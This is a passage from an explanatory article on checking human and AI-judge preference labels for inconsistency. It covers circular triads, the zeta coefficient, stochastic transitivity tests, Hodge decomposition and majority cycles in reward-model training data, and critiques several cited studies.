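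The checks are worth running regardless of these answers. Repeating 5 percent of items adds about 5 percent to the cost of labelling, and a developer would want to know how many labels are unstable, whatever the cause.

### Consistently applying the wrong criterion

An annotator can pass all four checks while applying the wrong criterion. For example, someone who always picks the longer response will pick it again next month, whichever side of the screen it appears on, and will probably rate it higher.

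Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the criteria and checking whether particular items work differently for different groups. A developer can also add pairs in which the criteria conflict. For example, if annotators are told to choose the more accurate response, some pairs could set a short, correct answer against a long one with a factual error. An annotator who wrongly picks the long answer both times still has perfect repeat agreement on that pair.

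## Counting contradictions in one annotator's choices

Annotators can contradict themselves without seeing the same pair twice, by preferring response A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count these circular triads using only the number of comparisons each response won.

### From win counts to zeta

The annotator first compares every pair among n responses to one prompt and picks a winner each time. The auditor then takes these steps:

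1. Count each response's wins, s.
2. Calculate s(s − 1)/2 for each response and add up the results.
3. Subtract that total from the number of triads, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. This gives the number of circular triads.
4. Divide by the largest number possible, which is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even.
5. Subtract the result from 1 to get the coefficient of consistence, zeta.

The second step counts the transitive triads. In a transitive triad, one response beats both of the others, whereas in a circular triad each response wins once. A response with s wins is therefore the best in s(s − 1)/2 transitive triads, one for each pair of responses it beat.

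In this example, an annotator has compared five responses.

| Response | Beats | Wins | s(s − 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the ten triads are transitive, so three are circular. Five responses can produce at most five circular triads, so zeta is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If every choice were a coin toss, the three choices in a triad would have eight equally likely outcomes, two of them circular. On average, 2.5 of the ten triads would then be circular, giving a slightly higher zeta of 0.5.

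This annotator may still be quite careful, because a single misclick could have produced all three circular triads. Each of them contains the choice of E over A. If the annotator had picked A instead, the wins would have been 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and zeta would have been 1.

A misclick between A and B would have gone unnoticed, because B, A, C, D, E is also a consistent ranking. Reversing one choice in a perfect ranking creates one circular triad for every response ranked between the two. Zeta therefore falls most when the mistake is on an obvious pair, whose responses are far apart in the ranking, and does not change when they are neighbours. An auditor who gets a low value should check whether one choice appears in most of the circular triads, and ask the annotator to compare that pair again.

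### How many responses a test needs

An annotator who chooses at random can produce a perfect ranking. Five responses make ten pairs, which allow 1,024 sets of choices, and 120 of these form a ranking with no contradictions. Random choices therefore give a perfect zeta 11.7 percent of the time, so no result from five responses can be significant at the 5 percent level.

With six responses, the probability of getting no circular triads by chance falls to 720 in 32,768, or 2.2 percent. An annotator with even one circular triad would still miss significance at the 5 percent level, because the probability of getting at most one by chance is 5.1 percent. With seven responses, a result with up to three circular triads out of a possible 14 would be significant.

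| Responses | Pairs | Most circular triads possible | Average zeta from coin-tossing | Zeta if 5% of triads are circular | Chance of a perfect ranking by coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 14 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 28 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.02% |
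| 30 | 435 | 1,120 | 0.09 | 0.82 | Practically 0 |

If an annotator chooses by coin toss, zeta averages 3/(n + 1) for odd n and 3/(n + 2) for even n, so it falls towards 0 as the number of responses, n, grows. A zeta of 0.5 is no better than chance with five responses but far better than chance with 30, so values for different n are not comparable. The share of triads that are circular is easier to compare, because coin-tossing makes a quarter of them circular on average, whatever the number of responses.

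Preference datasets rarely have seven responses to a prompt, but an auditor can add up the circular triads from many prompts. In the design suggested earlier, each annotator judges 100 prompts with three responses each. An annotator who chose by coin toss would make 25 of those triads circular on average, and 17 or fewer only about 4 percent of the time. Doing better than chance is a low standard, because an annotator who has a firm ranking but mistakenly chooses against it 20 percent of the time makes 16 percent of triads circular on average and would probably meet it.

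### Slips, close calls and shifting criteria

In *From Top-Right to User-Right*, Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík (2024) used zeta in a study of where people prefer labels on a map. They calculated it separately for each participant, which matters because pooled choices can be circular even when each person's choices are transitive. They list three possible causes of inconsistency: an incompetent judge, changes in attention, and objects that are too alike.

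Circular triads don't contradict the Bradley-Terry model when responses are similar in quality. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7, and therefore A to C with probability 0.845, as the model predicts. If the three choices are independent, they will be circular 15 percent of the time. The model requires the probabilities to fit a scale, but individual choices still vary. With probabilities of 0.9 for the two neighbouring pairs, the rate falls to 2 percent. A developer could lower the rate of circular triads, and raise raw agreement, by choosing responses that differ more in quality.

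An annotator can also produce circular triads without making mistakes, for example by deliberately picking the more accurate response when the accuracy scores differ by at least two points, and the shorter one otherwise.

| Response | Accuracy | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 300 |
| B | 8 | 200 |
| C | 7 | 100 |

This annotator prefers B to A and C to B because B is shorter than A and C is shorter still, but prefers A to C because A is more accurate. This is a sensible way to choose, and the annotator would make the same circular choices every time.

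Repeated pairs help to separate this case from carelessness. If an annotator has a firm ranking and slips with probability e on each choice, the expected share of circular triads is e(1 − e). Repeat agreement is 1 − 2e(1 − e), so the share of circular triads should be half the share of choices that change when the pair is repeated. Someone who repeats 80 percent of choices should make about 10 percent of triads circular, or fewer if the slips are mostly on close calls. If 25 percent are circular, slips alone don't explain the result, and the annotator may be applying different criteria to different pairs. The calculation assumes that slips are independent and that annotators don't remember their first answers.

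*The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (Do, LaViola and McMahan, 2020) includes an example of one participant's choices. The participant saw 12 colours in pairs and chose the one that looked nearer. The win counts were 11, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, which imply 18 circular triads, out of a maximum of 70, and a zeta of 0.74. About 8 percent of all triads were circular, far fewer than the 25 percent expected by chance. People comparing two AI responses have more criteria to weigh than people judging which colour looks nearer, so this figure can't replace a measurement on preference data.

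### Estimating zeta from incomplete comparisons

If the annotator has compared only some of the pairs, win counts are not enough. The auditor has to find every complete triad and check whether it is circular. Pokharel and colleagues then estimate zeta as

zeta = 1 − (circular triads found / complete triads found) × f(n),

where f(n) is the number of triads among n responses divided by the largest possible number of circular ones. It equals 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n.

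The denominator of the first fraction has to be a number of triads, not pairs. Five responses form ten triads and ten pairs, so a program that confuses the two would pass a test on a complete set of five but give wrong answers for every other size.

Suppose the comparisons among 20 responses include 31 complete triads, two of them circular. The circular share is 6.5 percent and f(20) is 3.45, so the estimate of zeta is 0.78. But two circular triads out of 31 are compatible with a true share of about 1 to 21 percent, and so with a zeta of 0.26 to 0.97, even if the triads are independent. The estimate can also be negative, although zeta cannot. Ten circular triads out of 31 would give −0.11.

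Software that skips a comparison when earlier answers already imply the result would bias the estimate, because the choice of pairs would then depend on the annotator's answers.

Pokharel and colleagues use the same formula to argue that language models' mistakes differ from those in a Bradley-Terry model. In their version, each new item is a fixed distance below the last, so as n grows, most comparisons become easy and zeta approaches 1. But when three language models compared homeless households or emergency patients by urgency, the share of circular triads stayed about the same as n grew.

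The way they varied n seems to guarantee this result. They drew random subsets of items from a single collection of comparisons. The triads in a random subset are a random sample of all the triads, so the average share of circular ones is the same for every subset size, whatever mistakes the judge makes. Choices generated by a Bradley-Terry model would show the same flat line if sampled this way.

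### Transitive but unstable

Repeating pairs to check an annotator's consistency costs money. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes measuring transitivity instead. Annotators compare all the pairs in a set of triads, and the auditor calculates a chance-corrected coefficient from the share of triads that are transitive. This takes only one session, and annotators don't have to judge any pair twice. Amidei illustrates the method with invented data.

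Transitivity and repeatability are different properties, however, as four hypothetical annotators show. Each compares the same three responses in two sessions.

| Annotator | Repeat agreement | Share of triads that are circular |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to one ranking | 1.00 | 0% |
| Makes up a random ranking in each session and follows it | 0.50 | 0% |
| Always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A | 1.00 | 100% |
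| Tosses a coin for every choice | 0.50 | 25% |

The two middle rows adapt cases that Pokharel and colleagues use to make the same point about ranking methods. Annotators are unlikely to invent a random ranking, but one who judges by accuracy on Monday and friendliness on Tuesday may be perfectly transitive within each day and still fail to repeat many choices.

Pokharel and colleagues found a similar separation in practice. Of the three small language models they tested, LLaMA had the highest zeta on all four datasets, but Qwen's final rankings were the most similar from one run to the next. This only roughly compares transitivity with repeat agreement, because the similarity of final rankings also depends on how many comparisons go into them. In their simulations with zeta held at 0.5, the correlation between two rankings rose from about 0.55 with 20 items to 0.79 with 100.

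Amidei also warns that the method is less suitable for general criteria such as "overall quality", because annotators may judge different pairs on different aspects. This is a serious limitation for preference data, since "Which response is more helpful?" also relies on a general criterion.

### Ties

Zeta requires a winner in every pair. Older advice was to tell an undecided judge to toss a mental coin. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, argues that it is better to accept ties and count them. Three responses can then form seven kinds of triad, three of which are inconsistent:

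- A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.
- A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie.
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

The original maximum no longer applies when ties are allowed. Without ties, four responses can produce at most two circular triads. But if A beats B, C beats D, and every other pair ties, all four triads are inconsistent. Dividing by the old maximum of two would give a zeta of −1.

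An annotator can produce the last kind of triad without being inconsistent in the ordinary sense. Suppose an annotator only notices quality differences larger than one point, and responses A, B and C deserve scores of 5.0, 4.4 and 3.8. The annotator can't tell A from B or B from C, but can tell A from C. All three judgments follow from one scale and one threshold. It makes sense to report these triads separately from the circular ones, which a threshold can't explain.

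Ties also complicate the correction for chance. Amidei assumes that a random annotator chooses A, B and "tie" equally often. Of the 27 possible outcomes for a triad, 13 are then transitive, so the expected share is 48 percent. But if an annotator declares ties only 10 percent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, 67 percent of triads will be transitive by chance. Amidei's coefficient would then be about 0.36 for someone who hasn't read a single response. An auditor can avoid this by calculating the expected share from the annotator's own tie rate t:

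t³ + 1.5t(1 − t)² + 0.75(1 − t)³.

Without ties, the expected share of triads that are transitive by chance is 75 percent. This high chance level only means that the auditor needs more triads, although Amidei considers the measure unsuitable when there are no ties. The coefficient becomes 1 minus four times the share of circular triads, which zeta also approaches for large n.

### Contradictions in the choices of AI judges

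Language models now supply many of the labels in preference datasets, and they can compare every pair cheaply. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both since superseded. The judges compared three AI systems' answers to each of 805 prompts. The researchers gave each judge every pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaged its stated probabilities of preferring one answer.

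Their hard measure is the share of prompts on which the three preferences are not transitive. They treat averages between 0.475 and 0.525 as ties, but also report results without this rule.

| Quality of the three systems | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
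| Best two close, third far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Most of the inconsistency comes from ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo's inconsistency rate is over 20 percent, but almost all of that disappears without the tie rule. The model often chose an answer based on its position, so averaging the two orders gave values near one half, which the rule counts as ties.

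The low figures don't show that GPT-3.5-Turbo is a good judge. Xu and colleagues suggest that, after they averaged out the effect of position, its choices were transitive because of other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

GPT-4-Turbo was most inconsistent when the systems were close in quality, and the order of the answers played a large part. In the last row of the table, 68 prompts had non-transitive preferences under the tie rule. In 67 of them, swapping the order changed the preferred answer in at least one comparison. Only one of the 217 prompts on which order made no difference was non-transitive. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the sole cause and that the judge's criteria may themselves work like rock-paper-scissors, but a single case is weak evidence for that.

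Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering made its choices less dependent on position, but raised the number of prompts with non-transitive choices from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of criteria lowered the number only to 64, a difference that could easily be chance.

The soft measure is meant to catch smaller departures. For each pair in a triad, Xu and colleagues use the other two preferences to predict the third with the Bradley-Terry model, then average the distance between the predicted and observed probabilities over the three pairs. In their example, which uses win rates over all prompts, GPT-4-Turbo, this time a contestant, won 50 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent.

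The printed formula for the prediction has the wrong sign in the exponent, so it gives the probability of the opposite choice. For anyone reusing the measure, the correct prediction for A over B is 1/(1 + e^(s(B,C) − s(A,C))), where s(A,C) is the log-odds of preferring A to C.

The soft measure can be positive even when preferences aren't circular. This happens when a ranking fits the choices but the Bradley-Terry probabilities don't, as in the earlier example with a preference of 70 percent on every pair. The measure is also unstable when a judge is nearly certain. If the judge prefers A to C with probability 0.99 and B to C with probability 0.999, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that it will prefer B to A 91 percent of the time. A difference of less than one percentage point between two confident answers implies a strong preference for B over A that may not exist.

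Xu and colleagues note that human preferences may also be non-transitive, but they didn't test this.

### Removing contradictory labels

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, tried to train a more consistent AI judge by removing contradictory labels from its training data. They report that 67.96 percent of the preferences of Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, were non-transitive. This percentage is a share of responses, not triads. A response counts if it belongs to a cyclic group, in which a chain of preferences or ties leads from every response to every other.

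One contradiction can put every response in such a group. In the five-response example above, choosing E over A is enough to make the figure 100 percent, although only three of the ten triads are circular. Yu and colleagues tested judges on seven responses per question. With that many, a judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would score about 96 percent, so 68 percent is well below chance.

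Their filter ranks the responses within each cyclic group by number of wins, treats equal counts as ties, and deletes every label that doesn't match this order. In the five-response example, A and B have three wins each, and D and E have one each. The filter would delete the suspicious choice, E over A, but it would also delete A over B and D over E, which may be good labels.

Yu and colleagues removed about 20 percent of the labels that Qwen2.5-Max had produced and trained a smaller model on the rest. For that model, 50.5 percent of responses were in cyclic groups, compared with 64.3 percent for a model trained on all the labels. Removing 20 percent at random made little difference, so the improvement came from which labels they removed and not from the smaller dataset.

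The filtered model's agreement with people rose much less, from 66.5 to 67.1 percent on average over five training sets. It rose for four of the sets and stayed the same for the fifth. The test covered about 650 questions, so each agreement rate has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 4 points, though the error in the difference is probably smaller because both models judged the same questions. The filter clearly made the judge more consistent, but any gain in accuracy was small.

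A developer working with human labels could use the same graph to choose pairs for the annotator to label again, instead of deleting them. If the annotator still prefers E to A a week later, the contradiction is probably not a misclick, and deleting the label would remove evidence of how that person chooses.

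## Testing whether pooled choices fit a single ranking

Suppose three annotators rank the same three responses. One ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A and the third C-A-B. None of them makes a circular choice, so each has a perfect zeta. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's choices are circular.

This is a majority cycle, known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox. A reward model learns from pooled choices, so a developer needs to test the pooled choices as well as each person's choices.

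### From a rough order to exact probabilities

Pooled choices can fit a ranking loosely or exactly. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how worms choose between smells, describes the three standard grades of stochastic transitivity (transitivity for choice probabilities). The Bradley-Terry model adds a stricter condition. The table applies all four conditions to a case where 80 percent of annotators prefer A to B and 70 percent prefer B to C.

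| Condition | Requirement for the share who prefer A to C | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two shares | At least 70% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two shares | At least 80% |
| Bradley-Terry | The odds equal the other two odds multiplied together | Exactly 90.3% |

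If 60 percent prefer A to C, the choices pass the weak condition and fail the other three. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores still rank the responses A, B, C, but they predict shares of 67, 57 and 73 percent, when the actual shares were 80, 70 and 60. Each prediction is off by 13 points. These errors may not matter to a developer who only wants to know which response is best, but they matter more in training, where the size of the score difference affects how strongly the model favors one response.

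### Noise that looks like a cycle

A majority cycle in a dataset doesn't prove that the population has circular preferences. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C, and 0.692 for A over C, which fit Bradley-Terry exactly. If three different annotators vote on each pair, their majorities will form a cycle in about 19 percent of such triads, compared with 25 percent if the annotators chose at random.

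Collecting more labels helps distinguish a real cycle from noise. The last column of this table assumes that 60 percent of the population prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. All votes are independent.

| Labels per pair | Triads with a majority cycle if the probabilities fit Bradley-Terry | Triads with a majority cycle if the population's preferences are circular |
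|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 28% |
| 3 | 19% | 32% |
| 9 | 12% | 41% |
| 25 | 4% | 61% |

With three labels per pair, a real cycle is hard to distinguish from a ranking with close calls.

The expected rate also depends on how annotators are assigned to pairs. Suppose the same three annotators judge all three pairs, each following their own ranking. If they draw these rankings at random in a way that gives the same probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.692, majority cycles occur in only 4 percent of triads instead of 19. A difference in raw cycle counts between two datasets may therefore reflect only how their developers assigned the work.

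A better method is to fit the Bradley-Terry model, simulate new labels from it many times, and count how often the simulated labels contain at least as many cycles as the real ones. Each simulation has to have the same number of labels on each pair as the real data. If each annotator judged several pairs from one prompt, the simulation should also draw a whole ranking for each annotator, or the expected number of cycles will be too high.

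### When the pool is circular and the people are not

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that psychologists have often mistaken changing preferences for circular ones. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so every choice follows from that day's ranking by distance.

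The same arithmetic applies to a pool of annotators, with people in place of days. If every annotator follows some ranking, the shares in any triad must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The advisor's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Another advisor in the example chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 70 percent of the time. These choices look more sensible and pass weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above 1.

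The test can show whether a majority cycle means that some annotators chose circularly. If 70 percent prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A, the left-hand side is again 1.1. An annotator whose choices are transitive can agree with at most two of these majorities, while one who chooses circularly can agree with all three. Annotators agree with 2.1 of them on average, so at least 10 percent must have chosen circularly, through error or otherwise.

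Regenwetter and colleagues also object to measuring intransitivity by counting cycles, partly because, as with zeta, one reversed choice can create a single cycle or many. A group with few cycles can fail a proper statistical test that a group with many cycles passes. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, similarly argue that a brain study's "index of intransitivity" has no basis in a model of choice.

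Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequality on data from more than 20 studies and found violations no more often than the 5 percent expected by chance. The data included Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment with gambles, the most influential source of the claim that people's preferences are circular. However, the data were repeated choices by individuals, not pooled judgments of text.

Passing the triangle inequality is weak evidence of transitivity, as Birnbaum (2011) shows in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*. In one of his invented examples, someone judges three pairs in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 they make the opposite choices. Every round is circular, but the pooled proportions give 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which passes.

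Birnbaum proposes looking at whole patterns of choices instead of totals, and showing each pair twice in a round to estimate how often the annotator makes a mistake. In another invented dataset of 200 rounds, the totals easily satisfy the triangle inequality. But the patterns almost perfectly fit a model in which the annotator's true preferences are circular in 66 percent of rounds and the annotator makes mistakes about 20 percent of the time. The best model with only transitive preferences fits badly.

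Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the published evidence against transitivity is weak, but he disagrees with them about how to look for such evidence. For preference data, his approach seems safer if the same annotators judged all three pairs.

### Splitting the choices into a ranking and a cycle

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) uses the Hodge decomposition to measure how much of the data a ranking can explain, which a yes-or-no test of transitivity doesn't show. The decomposition splits the observed margins between responses into a part that fits a set of scores and a cyclic part, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

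Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. The margin is the share for one response minus the share for the other, so the margins are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If every pair has the same number of labels, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Add up each response's margins and divide by the number of responses. A gets (0.6 − 0.2)/3 = 0.133, and B and C each get −0.067.
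2. Subtract the scores to get the ranking part, which is 0.2 for A over B, 0 for B over C, and −0.2 for C over A.
3. Subtract the ranking part from the margins. This leaves a cyclic part of 0.4 on every pair.

The squared margins add up to 0.56. The ranking part accounts for 0.08 of this and the cyclic part for 0.48, or about 86 percent. The two parts always add up to the total because the scores are a least-squares fit.

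Jiang and colleagues call the leftover a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The scores describe the choices well when it is small, but no ranking does when it is large. They stress that a large leftover need not come from error.

With more than three responses, the cyclic part splits into the curl, which shows up in complete triads, and the harmonic part, which runs around longer loops. If annotators compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and each response beats the next by 0.2, there are no complete triads and the whole pattern is harmonic. If they compare every pair, the harmonic part is always zero.

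A large curl with a small harmonic part suggests that the ranking is sound on a coarse scale but not a fine one. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second three foods to the first three. A developer with data like this could trust comparisons between good and bad responses but ignore the order within each group.

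The meaning of these percentages depends on the number of responses, because random noise is mostly cyclic when there are many. With n responses and equal numbers of labels on every pair, an average of (n − 2)/n of the noise is cyclic. That is a third for three responses and 93 percent for 30, so a cyclic share of 86 percent would be remarkable with three responses but not with 30.

**The choice of margin also affects the cyclic share.** When the margins are percentages, even shares that fit Bradley-Terry perfectly leave a small cyclic part, because the model adds log-odds, not percentages. Using log-odds as the margins removes this effect. In the example, this lowers the cyclic share only slightly, from 86 to 83 percent. Log-odds can't be used when annotators are unanimous, because they are then infinite.

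**Average ratings can hide a majority cycle completely.** Suppose the three annotators at the start of this section rate the responses instead.

| Annotator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The averages are equal, so the margins between them are all zero and there is no cyclic part. But two of the three annotators rate A above B, two rate B above C, and two rate C above A. If the same people rate every response, differences between average ratings can never be circular, even when majority preferences are. The cycle appears only if the developer counts votes instead of averaging ratings.

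### Testing whether the misfit is more than noise

Singh and Davidov point out that Jiang and colleagues gave no formal procedure for using the certificate, so there was no threshold for deciding when a leftover was too large. Singh and Davidov supply one with a test based on a statistic, R. To compute R, they square the gap between the observed and predicted margins for each pair, multiply it by the number of comparisons on that pair, and add up the results.

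If the scores fit and the noise is normally distributed with variance σ², R/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of pairs compared, minus the number of responses, plus 1. A complete triad has one degree of freedom, and a full set of comparisons among 30 responses has 406.

In the Hodge example, the misfit is 0.4 on each of three pairs. With ten labels per pair, R is 10 × 3 × 0.4² = 4.8. If the noise has a variance of 1, R exceeds the 5 percent threshold of 3.84, so the cycle is probably real. With five labels per pair, R would be 2.4, which chance could easily produce. The cycle accounts for 86 percent of the squared total in both cases.

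Singh and Davidov compared their test with what they call the Kendall-Smith test, an older method that counts circular triads in the majority's choices. They simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and built in two overlapping circular triads. All the tests had a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Test | How often it detected the misfit |
|---|---|
| Count of circular triads | 7.8% |
| Count that also uses the size of the margins | 49.6% |
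| Singh and Davidov's test | 81.8% |

Counting circular triads detected cycles barely more often than it raised false alarms. The count uses only the direction of each majority, and two circular triads are hard to detect among the 4,060 triads that 30 items form.

A specialised test, aimed at the triads an auditor suspects are cyclic, can detect misfit even more often than the general test. With three fairly weak cyclic triads, the specialised test detected the misfit 71 percent of the time, against 37 percent for the general test. But when Singh and Davidov made the cycles stronger and aimed the specialised test at the wrong triads, it detected the misfit only 35 percent of the time, while the general test almost never missed it. The general test is therefore the safer choice for an auditor who has no firm suspicion about which triads are cyclic.

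The test is also weaker when some pairs have far fewer labels than others. In a simulation where a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest had five at most, it found a single weak cycle 11 percent of the time. Leaving the pairs with few comparisons out of the total raised this to 68 percent, but only because the cycle lay among the remaining pairs. The test would have missed a cycle anywhere else.

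Singh and Davidov ran their test on data with at most one label per pair and specified which six items were cyclic. Using a random half of all pairs, the test detected the misfit 55 percent of the time among 30 items and 42 percent of the time among 200. With a third of the pairs, the rates were 43 and 31 percent. Singh and Davidov acknowledge that the suspect items are usually unknown in practice, and that finding them may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

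**Most preference labels are choices between A and B, which the theory doesn't fully cover.** Singh and Davidov suggest comparing the observed shares with the Bradley-Terry predictions in the same way. They report encouraging preliminary experiments but don't consider the method fully satisfactory, because it ignores that the data are binary.

Pearson's chi-squared partly solves this by dividing each squared gap by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted share. In the Hodge example, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that 60 percent prefer A to B, 50 percent B to C, and 40 percent C to A. Each prediction is 20 points below the observed share. With ten labels per pair, the statistic is 4.9, close to the 4.8 above. The chi-squared threshold is only approximate with so few labels, so simulating from the fitted model is a safer way to set it.

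An auditor can also add up the statistics from many prompts. For 100 prompts with three responses each, the total has 100 degrees of freedom and a threshold of about 124. A statistic of 1.5 is unremarkable for a single prompt, but an average of 1.5 across all 100 gives a total of 150, which is strong evidence of misfit in at least one prompt.

Rejecting the Bradley-Terry model doesn't prove that the majority's preferences are circular. In the earlier example, where 70 percent chose A over B, B over C and A over C, the ranking A, B, C agrees with every majority even though the model doesn't fit the percentages. Singh and Davidov note that preferences are intransitive only if the cyclic part outweighs the ranking part.

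They applied the test to basketball, where it rejected a single ranking of the 30 NBA teams in all nine seasons they examined, though only narrowly in 2023–24. To identify the teams responsible, they went back to looking for circular triads in win rates and flagged 12 teams for that season. This step is less convincing because two NBA teams meet only a few times a season, so noise alone would create many circular triads. Teams flagged in one season had a 51 percent chance of being flagged the next, compared with 39 percent for the others.

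### Agreement does not reveal a majority cycle

Kendall and Babington Smith also devised a coefficient of agreement, u, for several annotators who compare every pair. Take any two annotators and any pair of responses, and count how often the annotators make the same choice. If S is the number of matches over all combinations of m annotators and n responses,

u = 2S / [m(m − 1)/2 × n(n − 1)/2] − 1.

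S divided by the bracketed term is the raw agreement, so u is twice the raw agreement minus one. For forced choices, u equals the chance-corrected coefficient that an auditor would already have calculated. The minimum of u is −1/m for an odd number of annotators and −1/(m − 1) for an even number, because large groups can't all disagree with each other.

The three annotators who rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B split two to one on every pair. Their raw agreement is one third, and u is −1/3, the lowest possible value for three annotators. Annotators who rank A-B-C, A-C-B and B-C-A also split two to one on every pair and have the same u, but their majority preferences form the ranking A-B-C instead of a cycle. It is therefore impossible to tell from u alone whether the majority preferences fit a single ranking.

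High agreement rules out some cycles. If every annotator's choices are transitive, the three majorities in a cycle can't add up to more than 200 percent, which keeps u for that triad below 1/3. A dataset's overall u can be higher than this even when there are cycles on particular prompts, so the auditor has to calculate u for each triad.

### How likely majority cycles are

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no ties, a reward model can give the higher score to the response most annotators prefer in every pair if and only if there are no majority cycles. They also show that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking every triad is enough if annotators have compared every pair.

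This is a much weaker demand than Bradley-Terry makes, because the scores only have to put the responses in the right order.

Liu and colleagues estimate that, with three responses, about 6 percent of possible populations have a majority cycle. They treated every way of dividing people among the six possible rankings as equally likely, which isn't true of real populations. Cycles will be rarer if most people dislike the same response, so the 6 percent is only an illustration.

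Their main result is that as the number of responses grows, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. It holds for any fixed number of annotators from three upwards, under either of two assumptions about how each annotator independently draws a ranking:

- Under "impartial culture", every ranking is equally likely.
- Under the Luce model, each response has a weight. An annotator picks a favorite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those remaining, and so on. The weights have to stay within fixed limits however many responses there are.

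Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models fail, with high probability, to capture human preferences, but their proof supports a narrower conclusion. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random annotator prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a reward model could represent the whole population's preference probabilities exactly. The cycles arise because a handful of annotators is a noisy sample of that population, as in the earlier example where 4 percent of triads were circular.

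So the result matters if the developer wants to satisfy the majority of those particular annotators. If the annotators are a sample from a wider public, the cycles are sampling error, and a model should smooth them away. Populations can have real majority cycles, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

A prompt with many responses can also easily have "at least one cycle" by chance. If three annotators rank at random, each triad has a 5.6 percent chance of being circular. Nine responses form 84 triads, so random rankings would produce nearly five cycles on average. A typical prompt, with two responses, can't have any cycles.

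Even a real cycle may be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the first three form a cycle but a majority prefers the fourth to each of them. No reward model can get every pair right, but the fourth response is clearly the best. Nash learning from human feedback trains on the probability that people prefer one response to another, so it doesn't need a single score for each response. Liu and colleagues show that it would produce a mixture of responses when no response beats all the others.

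### Models that allow for cycles

Some developers have tried to build reward models that can represent cyclic preferences, like those in rock-paper-scissors. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give each response an ordinary score and a short list of numbers. The model predicts the log-odds that one response is preferred to another by adding the difference in their scores to a term calculated from their two lists, and this term can represent cycles. The method is in effect a trainable version of the Hodge decomposition.

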